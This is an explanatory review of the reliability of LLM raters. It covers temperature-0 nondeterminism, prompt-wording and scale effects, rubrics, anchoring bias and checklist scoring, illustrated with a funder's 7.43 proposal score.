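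### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make every run identical, though it should. Yagubyan repeated the pairwise comparisons at temperature 0 and counted how often a run differed from the most common verdict on its question. The rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Repeating the same rating can give different scores, partly because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

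A machine that always adds in the same order always gets the same sum, so rounding alone doesn't explain why two runs differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the missing cause, which researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. A provider's server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different values at busy times of day than at quiet ones. Willison (2025) quotes the original explanation, which adds that the problem is not specific to graphics chips.

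These differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token is most probable when the top two are nearly tied. A rater that gives "7" and "8" almost equal probabilities may then print either.

Ratings can vary more between identical runs when the rater writes out its reasoning first, because a rationale may run to hundreds of tokens and a change in one can change everything after it. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. Between identical runs, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the rater reasoned before its verdict, depending on the instructions, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only the verdict. Some of the verdict-only prompts also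 dropped other instructions, so the lack of reasoning may not account for the entire difference.

Even on the same platform, raters differ widely in how often their verdicts change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four raters ten times at temperature 0 through Google's cloud service. The rate of change ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for the least stable combination of rater and benchmark. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes and treats batching as a hypothesis.

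Engineers can remove the effect of batching. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some serving software has begun to include code that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Such code would make repeated scores match more often, but it would not remove the near-ties.

### Which items change

Average noise can be misleading because a few items often account for most of it. In Yagubyan's pairwise test at temperature 1, the median question had a departure rate of 4% for one rater and 6% for the other, but on the worst question, the most common verdict appeared in just 44% of runs.

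Yorke found that the unstable items were mostly close calls. When a separate run had rated the two answers equal overall, 43.4% of the outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when that run had shown a strong preference. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a smaller shift can change a verdict near the boundary.

A small average standard deviation can hide large changes in a few scores. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test, the average across 100 completions was 0.09 points, which seems negligible. But only about six completions changed score at all, so their standard deviations must have averaged about 1.5 points. If one run in three differed from the other two, it typically did so by around 3 points on a ten-point scale.

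The funder should measure how much repeated scores vary for proposals near the funding cut-off, because scores can be perfectly repeatable for forty hopeless proposals and still vary for the two competing for the last grant.

### Averages and neighbouring ranks

Averages over many items are much more stable. *ListQA* has 9,045 answers for each model. When GPT-OSS-120B rescored them five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean ranged from 0.2794 to 0.2811, the widest range of the three models tested. More than a tenth of its individual scores changed in at least one run, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The benchmark reports means to four decimals, of which the first two are safe against this noise and the third is approximately right.

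Yorke evaluated a model three times on the same 500 prompts and got overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, so even the units digit changed. A difference of about a point matters more when competitors' scores are close. Yorke used a leaderboard's own scoring method to rank the model against the 27 others listed there, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, checked their own benchmark for this problem. The benchmark ranks 39 models for use in German public administration. They had GPT-4o mini rate 200 answers per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.05. If their errors were independent, averaging 200 ratings would give an interval about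 0.014 wide for one run. That is within the reported range, so the errors appear to cancel much as independent errors would.

Those intervals are small compared with the full range of scores, which ran from 0.46 to 0.78 for summarization. But 39 models fall within that range, so the average gap between adjacent models is only about 0.008. On the other two tasks the average gaps were 0.006 and 0.009. The benchmark's task scores also include metrics that don't use an LLM rater, so the comparison is only approximate. Dalerci and colleagues nonetheless conclude that run noise is about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models, and recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

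The top of a ranking can still be stable across runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, Ayyagari found the same models in the top places in all ten runs, although some adjacent models in the middle swapped places. With the less stable Claude Sonnet raters, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

### Errors that repetition cannot detect

Repeated runs of one rater measure only the variation between its runs. They miss its overall severity and its tendency to score particular items higher or lower than other raters do, because every run shares them. These errors can be larger than the variation between runs. When Dalerci and colleagues had three different models rate the same answers, the standard deviation between raters was two to four times that between runs of one rater. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show a wider gap. The formula for the number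 of levels a rater can distinguish gives nine for Claude Haiku 4.5 when computed from its repeated runs, but about two when computed from its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini (0.627). Most of the nine levels therefore depended on which model did the rating, though the comparison can't identify which model was wrong because GPT-4.1-mini isn't a trusted reference.

Lowering the temperature can make false precision worse, because it makes scores more repeatable without necessarily improving the judgements. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traces 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats to the sampling temperature, but reports that temperature barely changed how severely the models scored. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching off random sampling lowered accuracy on the summary task by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Those drops are no larger than the ordinary variation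 between single runs, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they show no sign of a benefit. A majority vote over three random runs beat a single run for every model, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Norman and colleagues give the clearest example of a stable error. The most repeatable of their 17 raters on MT-Bench was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, with an alpha of 0.992. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels, its alpha was 0.979, but swapping the order changed 37% of its verdicts, and its chance-corrected agreement with those labels was only 0.289. Norman and colleagues could detect the bias only because they showed the raters each pair in both orders.

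## Experiments that change the prompt or the number scale

Researchers measure how much the prompt affects a score by keeping the item fixed and either rewording the request or asking for the same judgement on a different number scale. Repeated runs can't measure this because they all use the same prompt.

### Rewording the request

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 raters on 880 human-labeled items. Each rater judged each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was factually correct, and its partner asked whether it was accurate. The study used the raters' disagreement with themselves on identical prompts as a baseline, so random variation between runs did not count as an effect of wording.

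| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two chatbot answers | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical, but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed. Across the raters, most of the changes were a single point. If all of Haiku's changes were one point, differences in wording give its scores a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. In that case, a 3 and a 4 from different wordings are only just distinguishable, and a decimal place on either would be meaningless.

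Much of the loss on coherence comes from the number of options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into two groups, 4–5 and 1–3, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A five-point scale has four boundaries that a small shift can cross, while a yes-or-no question has one.

Among recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points of agreement on coherence and Llama 4 Scout lost 33. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones. The study includes no OpenAI models.

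A noisy rater can also seem insensitive to wording when it isn't. GLM-5.2 repeated its coherence score only 67% of the time on identical prompts and 62% of the time on reworded ones, an apparent loss of 5 percentage points. Its scores already varied so much on identical prompts that rewording could reduce agreement only a little further, so Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded cases like this from their averages.

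All of this assumes that both wordings ask for the same judgement, but Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent judges check their pairs. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did have annotators compare the five wordings for each task. The annotators rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, which is high, but the wordings may still differ somewhat in meaning.

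Five raters then applied these wordings to 12 datasets at a temperature near zero. On identical prompts, their agreement was 0.89 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Average agreement across wordings was far lower, though the paper gives it as 0.24 in its text and 0.40 in its main table. Ten freelance annotators working from the same wordings reached 0.80.

People therefore seem much less affected by rewording than these models are. But kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so a change from 7 to 8 counts as much as a change from 2 to 9. This matters most for the 1–10 scale, where kappa was 0.28 and many of the changes may have been small.

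Rewording the prompt can also change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under the five wordings. On one set of dialogue tasks the order never changed, but on SQuAD v2, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. This happened even though the raters' scores for correctness were steadier than their scores for dialogue, probably because strong models give similar answers to simple factual questions, so tiny changes in score are enough to reorder them. In Yagubyan's pairwise comparisons, a second prompt also changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases.

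### Wordings that make a rater stricter

Some wordings raise or lower nearly all the scores together, which in the earlier notation is a change in severity. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Zhang used twelve wordings of the rating prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The wordings followed four designs, which differed in whether the rater assessed claims one at a time and whether the prompt gave it an expert persona. Each design had three versions that differed only in surface phrasing.

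The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Surface phrasing alone changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. In all four designs, the third version of the prompt was the strictest for five of the six models, although its definition of harm was no stricter. One of these third versions called the rater a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another version used "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang suggests that such phrases may lead to different levels of strictness, but the experiment did not test individual phrases.

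The change in severity affected comparisons between models, because GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points over the same twelve wordings. DeepSeek V3 still ranked as the least safe every time, and MiniMax M2 as the safest or equal safest. In the middle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under nine wordings, less safe under two and equal under one. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark but produced most of the variation. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was right.

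In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether raters respond differently to real and cosmetic changes in a written safety policy. The raters judged whether the transcript of an AI agent's actions complied with the policy. Three annotators certified that the cosmetic rewrites kept the same duties, exceptions and thresholds. Even after subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed when the prompt was identical, these rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. For three of the four small models tested, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect. A deliberately more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the verdicts did depend on the policy's content.

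A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes under the cosmetic rewrites. This is good evidence that sensitivity to wording isn't inevitable, at least for yes-or-no verdicts. Numeric scores are a harder test because a rater's score can change even when its verdict doesn't.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller edits. They added typos to a rating prompt, inserted line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms, and ran seven raters at temperature 0. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates an unobserved quality from a set of scores. The version they used gives the probability that item $j$ receives a score of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$:

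$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the item's estimated quality, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more has a 50% probability, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the scores change with quality. Each prompt version has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they all share the same $\theta$. Since $\theta$ is estimated only from that rater's scores, it includes the rater's stable mistakes about an item.

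Choi and colleagues then measured how much quality varies among items with the same score. For each prompt version, they averaged this variance over the scores and called the average $V_p$. Their consistency measure is the standard deviation of $V_p$ across the versions divided by its mean. They accept a rater if this ratio is at most 0.10, a cut-off from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, and if the reliability of $\theta$ is at least 0.7.

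No rater passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for summaries, with values of 0.05 or 0.06, but failed on coherence, with a value of 0.29. For images, the values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, and none passed.

Even a pass is weak evidence that the digits are stable. If a synonym lowered every score by exactly one point, the same items would still share a score, the variance within each group would stay the same, and the consistency measure would be a perfect zero. The measure detects prompts that change how items are grouped, but it can miss a change of severity like the one in Zhang's experiment.

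Choi and colleagues also tested longer instructions and different numbers of scale points, using ratings of dialogue. Detailed instructions usually improved consistency. Adding step-by-step reasoning helped some raters further but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria. Moving from three scale points to five raised the reliability of $\theta$ for every rater on all three graded criteria. Moving from five to seven gave mixed results, so the benefit of adding points was already uncertain far below the 101 points of a 0–100 scale.

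### The same judgement on thirteen scales

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the permitted numbers. Their prompt asked for one score between a minimum and a maximum, based on correctness, completeness and quality. The thirteen scales included ordinary ones such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. They converted every score $x$ to a common 0–100 scale:

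$$S = 100 \times \frac{x-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}$$

When GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on different number scales across six benchmarks, 14.2% of its converted scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. If the model were only expressing a fixed rating on each scale, the converted scores would match apart from rounding.

| Scale | Mean converted score on Arena-Hard | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result, six benchmarks |
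|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 93.9 | 10.2% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 13.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 24.0% |

The odd scales raise the overall figure, and few people would use 0.74–1.48. On the scales that people do use, about one score in ten moved by more than 10 points. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–5 scale doesn't explain that, since it can shift a converted score by at most 10 points. Random variation between runs might explain some of it. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but report no second run on the 0–5 scale, so the share of scores that a rerun alone would have moved that far is unknown. Variation between runs can't account for the much higher rates on the odd scales unless those scales also make the rater's scores vary more from run to run.

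The means are a bigger problem for reporting scores with decimals. Switching from a 0–5 to a 0–10 scale lowered the Arena-Hard average from 97.4 to 93.3, although both scales are conventional and the answers were identical. An average over 500 answers has little random error, but the choice of scale changed even the units digit.

With two more benchmarks added, the rate of large differences averaged 19.9% on tasks that Kim and colleagues class as needing judgement, and 11.8% on mathematics, science and coding tasks with checkable answers. Individual benchmarks did not all fit this pattern. Arena-Hard, a judgement task, had a lower rate (9.9%) than AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (14.6%). The highest rate, 26.0%, was on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

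### Why 6.2–7.2 goes wrong

A further test, with 0–100 as the reference, moved the ends of the scale by small amounts.

| Scale | Most frequent score | The same score converted to 0–100 | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–100 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |

On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 78.9% of the answers. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, it gave 7.0 to 58.5% of them, even though the prompt allowed 7.2. The conversion turns 7.0 into (7.0 − 6.2)/1.0, or 80 out of 100, so answers that had received full marks appeared to lose a fifth of their quality. On the 6.0–7.0 scale, the model's tendency to answer 7.0 didn't cause this drop because 7.0 was the maximum.

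A bias toward round numbers partly explains the scores, but it doesn't explain why the rater gave 4.6 more often than 4.7. Nor does it explain why, on some scales whose ends aren't round numbers, such as 2.11–2.85, the rater gave the exact maximum most often. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear.

A sentence added to the prompt reserved the top score for a fully correct, perfect answer and the bottom score for a completely incorrect one. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Listing the permitted scores helped less on both. "Fully correct" is easier to define for a mathematics problem than for an open-ended answer, which a research proposal more closely resembles.

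### Stronger raters and stable rankings

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales with seventeen raters, on AIME and a set of expert science questions. GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points on 12.7% of answers, while Llama-3.1-8B's did so on 99.1%. Stronger raters were generally steadier, but Qwen3-8B was steadier than the larger Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.7-Plus, at 5.3%, was steadier than GPT-5.4.

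A rater can also tell good answers from bad ones while its scores are unstable. Llama-3.1-70B scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half, yet 94.0% of its scores changed by more than 10 points. Even GPT-5.4's scores differed by 3.7 points on average between the two scales. These shifts should concern a user who reports a score out of 100, though they may not matter for picking out the correct answers.

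Rankings were more stable than scores. GPT-5-mini put eight models in the same order on all six scales tested, on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. This was a fairly easy test because most of the models were far apart. The closest pair on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-12B, were 2.0 points apart on the 0–5 scale, 1.3 on the 0.74–1.48 scale and 4.4 on a scale from −2.35 to 7.85. The lead more than tripled between scales, so its size deserves little trust.

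### Which scale agrees best with people

Consistency between scales doesn't show which scale is best, because Kim and colleagues used 0–5 as a reference point, not as the truth. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM scores with human ones. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

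These results weakly favour the 0–5 scale. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with 150 items, each coefficient is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, 0–100 on sentence similarity, and 0–10 on MT-Bench.

The human annotators may also account for part of the poor result for 0–10. The six men agreed less with one another on that scale (0.836, against 0.904 on 0–5), and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six women's agreement with one another barely changed, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Because the drop depends so heavily on six students, it is weak evidence against the 0–10 scale.

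Kim and colleagues found that scores on a 0–10 scale stayed fairly close to those on 0–5, while Li and colleagues found that 0–10 agreed worst with people. Both can be true because the difference Li and colleagues measured between the two scales was small. The average gap between human and LLM scores grew from 11.1% of the scale on 0–5 to 12.2% on 0–10, or about one point in 100. Kim and colleagues' count of changes larger than 10 points would hardly register that.

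Li and colleagues' results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' where both measure the same thing. Li and colleagues calculated how well each model's scores matched across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench's open-ended answers. An ICC of 0.740 is enough to distinguish two or three levels. Some of the mismatch is ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at temperature 1.

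### Digits that depend on the prompt

The decimal digits in the funder's 7.43 therefore depend on the wording and the number scale as well as on the proposal. Always using the same prompt would make the scores comparable, but each score would still be partly arbitrary. It would also hide cases where two proposals would swap ranks under another reasonable wording.

Averaging over several wordings removes some of this error. When Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from five wordings, the correlation with human scores rose on three datasets, from 0.42 to 0.54, from 0.47 to 0.55 and from 0.49 to 0.54. No single wording was reliably better than the rest, so searching for the best one would probably have helped less. Averaging five random runs of one prompt might have produced part of the gain, but they did not test this.

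## Experiments on rubrics and anchors

The word "anchor" has two nearly opposite meanings in work on ratings. A verbal anchor is a rubric's description of what a particular score means, such as "7: the method is sound but the budget is unrealistic", and is meant to link the score to the item. Anchoring bias pulls the next score toward a number already in view, as when a rater gives a proposal 8 for clarity and then 8 for novelty mostly because it has just written an 8.

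The funder's prompt doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so adding verbal anchors seems an obvious way to fix a score of 7.43. Anchors might make scores more repeatable or more accurate, but they might only make different raters agree with one another, which helps little if the raters all misread the rubric in the same way.

### A description for every 20 points

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) gave two small open models a 0–100 scale with a description for each 20-point band. Each model rated 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers. The answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340.

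The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so careless human scoring or a lack of real differences between the answers can't explain the low figures. LLaMA-3-8B's scores differed from the human scores by 27.7 points on average, more than a whole band, and were mostly too high.

Only about eight of LLaMA-3-8B's 300 scores changed between runs. If one run in three differed, the average standard deviation of 0.28 points implies that those scores moved by roughly 22 points each. A rater that first picked a band and then always printed the same number for it would produce this pattern, but Tiwari did not test that explanation. Either way, the descriptions give no basis for single-point differences, because a 73 and a 74 fall under the same one.

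Tiwari didn't test a prompt without descriptions, so the experiment can't show that the descriptions caused the high repeatability. The longer instructions that Choi and colleagues tested, and the sentence reserving the top score for perfect answers, are better evidence that written detail can make scores steadier.

### Agreement without accuracy

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a clearer rubric makes model raters agree more with people or only with each other. The five raters included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim found the rubric clauses on which the raters disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them, adding examples of clear passes and failures where it could. They used no human ratings to choose or rewrite the clauses.

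On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert scores, the rewriting raised Krippendorff's alpha between the raters from 0.577 to 0.646. That is an increase from 1.9 to 2.1 distinguishable levels by the formula. Agreement with the experts did not improve. Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how two raters order each pair of items, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On sets of medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

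The clearest benefit of the rewriting was uniformity, since its effect on repeatability was mixed. After the rewriting, the share of pairs of identical runs that gave different scores rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Opus 5.5 and fell from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Han and Kim suggest a plausible reason. When a clause has several possible readings, an editor without human ratings can't know which one the experts meant, and if it picks the wrong one, every rater will apply it. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human ratings or the original instructions to settle what those clauses mean. The funder could likewise have its own staff decide what "feasible" means.

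Scored examples supply some of that missing human information. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added three essays (one high-scoring, one middling and one low-scoring) to essay-marking rubrics, along with background on the task. GPT-4o's agreement with human markers rose on all 13 traits tested, in one case from 0.452 to 0.554. But Llama 3.1 70B's agreement fell on seven, so even good examples need checking with the model that will use them.

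### A single rubric against more elaborate methods

If some detail helps, more might help further. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested that idea. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- The single rubric gives the model the task, the scale and a description of each score in one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
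- The list-of-items method judges each required element in a separate call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into a weighted hierarchy of smaller criteria.
- DSPy, a software tool, searches for a prompt that lowers the error on practice examples.

Each benchmark used one of the two splitting methods. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale's range.

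| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split into parts | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ (biology answers) | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA (transcripts of AI agents ordering DNA) | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric on larger models with the same rubric on a weaker rater, either GPT-4.1 nano or Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. Because this comparison doesn't test these methods against each other, it is mostly evidence for using a better model.

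The single rubric still did better overall. Criteria decomposition had a larger error than the single rubric for all five models on both benchmarks where RAND used it. The list of items was also worse for all five on TwistDNA. On BioTAQ, where a question could have up to 22 required elements, the list did better for the three weaker models and worse for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

The very poor HarmBench result for metaprompting deserves less weight because four of the five models had almost the same error with the rewritten rubric, 43.6% or 43.7%. This looks more like the effect of one faulty rubric than a general problem with detail. On essays, metaprompting and the single rubric performed about equally for most models.

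These results are not evidence against verbal anchors, because the single rubric already described every score. Dev and colleagues also ran each method only once, at temperature 0, so they measured accuracy but not repeatability. Even their best method had an error of 13.4%, or about 0.7 points per essay on the 1-to-6 scale, which gives little reason to report decimals.

### Adding up yes-or-no criteria

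Checklist scoring replaces one overall judgement with many small ones. Malaquias et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, explain that judging one criterion is simpler than giving an overall score, which requires the rater to weigh everything at once and doesn't show how it did so. The checklist total also looks like a finely graded measurement.

Suppose the funder writes 20 yes-or-no criteria and counts the yeses. There are 21 possible totals, from 0 to 20, and each criterion is worth five points out of 100. Errors in the verdicts limit how many of these totals a reader can tell apart. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design software specifications, a single LLM verdict matched a human reviewer's about 90% of the time, as often as two reviewers matched each other. So 10% is a reasonable, if rough, error rate for this example.

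For $n$ criteria with an error rate of $p$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors on any two criteria for the same proposal, the standard error of the total is

$$\text{SEM} = \sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the SEM is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or 1.34 criteria. But a rater may wrongly mark several criteria as met because a proposal is polished, which makes $\rho$ greater than 0. The last column below assumes that real differences between proposals give the totals a standard deviation of 4 criteria.

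| Correlation between errors | SEM, in criteria | Smallest detectable difference, in criteria | Equivalent number of independent criteria | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Even if the errors on different criteria are independent, the 21 totals represent only about four distinguishable levels. If the errors have a fairly weak correlation of 0.2, that number falls to about two, and two proposals would need to differ by more than eight criteria for the gap to exceed the usual threshold. Adding criteria then helps very little, because their errors are correlated with those on the existing criteria.

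Criteria can also overlap in content. "The aims are clear" and "the research question is well defined" are nearly the same criterion counted twice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics, measures how similar the criteria's scores are across the same set of responses and treats that similarity as redundancy.

Huynh and colleagues compared the two formats on answers from InfoBench, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions. Three experts had given each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it. The table shows how well the models agreed with the experts, measured by Kendall's τ.

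| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each in its own prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The overall score did better, but the comparison is not quite fair, because each row compares the models with human ratings in the same format, and yes-or-no answers contain many more ties. The gap between the last two rows is much harder to dismiss. When the models answered all the questions in one prompt, their probabilities leaned heavily toward "yes", which is the kind of shared error that makes 20 criteria only as informative as a handful.

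The experts' own overall scores and checklist results had a rank correlation (τ) of only about 0.53 to 0.55, so the two formats partly measure different things. A missing heading counts as much as a fatal flaw on a checklist with equal weights, while a person giving an overall score gives the fatal flaw more weight.

Some evidence favours splitting an overall score into separately scored criteria. *Thomson* (2026) reports that a single overall score from an LLM rater correlated at just 0.35 with the judgements of four legal experts, and its developers score criteria separately instead. Two options per criterion seem to work better than three. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that removing a "partly satisfied" option raised agreement with humans by about 20 percentage points, though some of that gain comes automatically from having fewer choices. A checklist also shows the funder which criteria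 a proposal failed, which is a good reason to use one even if the total is no more precise.

### Numbers already in view

The lean toward "yes" may mean that a rater's earlier verdicts influence its later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had reported that when GPT-4 scored several qualities of a summary in one output, its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores.

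A high correlation could also mean that GPT-4 judged a good summary to be good in every respect. Changing the order of the qualities is a more direct test of anchoring. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement with experts on coherence was slightly lower when it scored coherence third (0.359) or last (0.368) than when it scored coherence first (0.400).

These models are now old. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, distinguish four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts do, and far more sharply than crowd workers. This is only indirect evidence about anchoring, because the models scored each criterion in a separate prompt and so had no earlier score to copy.

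The prompt can also contain numbers. For example, the funder might include an old proposal marked 7.4 as a guide. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a financial advice assistant and found that a single example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. This led to their study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had five models rate answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0 and changed one part of the prompt at a time. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

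| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Score descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A in place of 1 to 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals in place of 1 to 5 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer marked 5 added | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

The first four changes don't alter the rubric's meaning, and they barely affected GPT-4o's correlation with human scores, which stayed between 0.56 and 0.60. Yet up to a quarter of its scores changed, so for those answers the choice between, say, a 3 and a 4 was close to arbitrary.

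A reference answer, by contrast, adds information. Using one marked 5 gave some of the best agreement with human scores. But when the reference was marked from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to that mark. This looks like anchoring bias, but each mark came with a different reference text, written to deserve it, so the text could have influenced the scores as well as the number. Separating the two effects would require putting different marks on the same text. Until somebody does that, an example with full marks is a safer choice for the funder than the old example marked 7.4.

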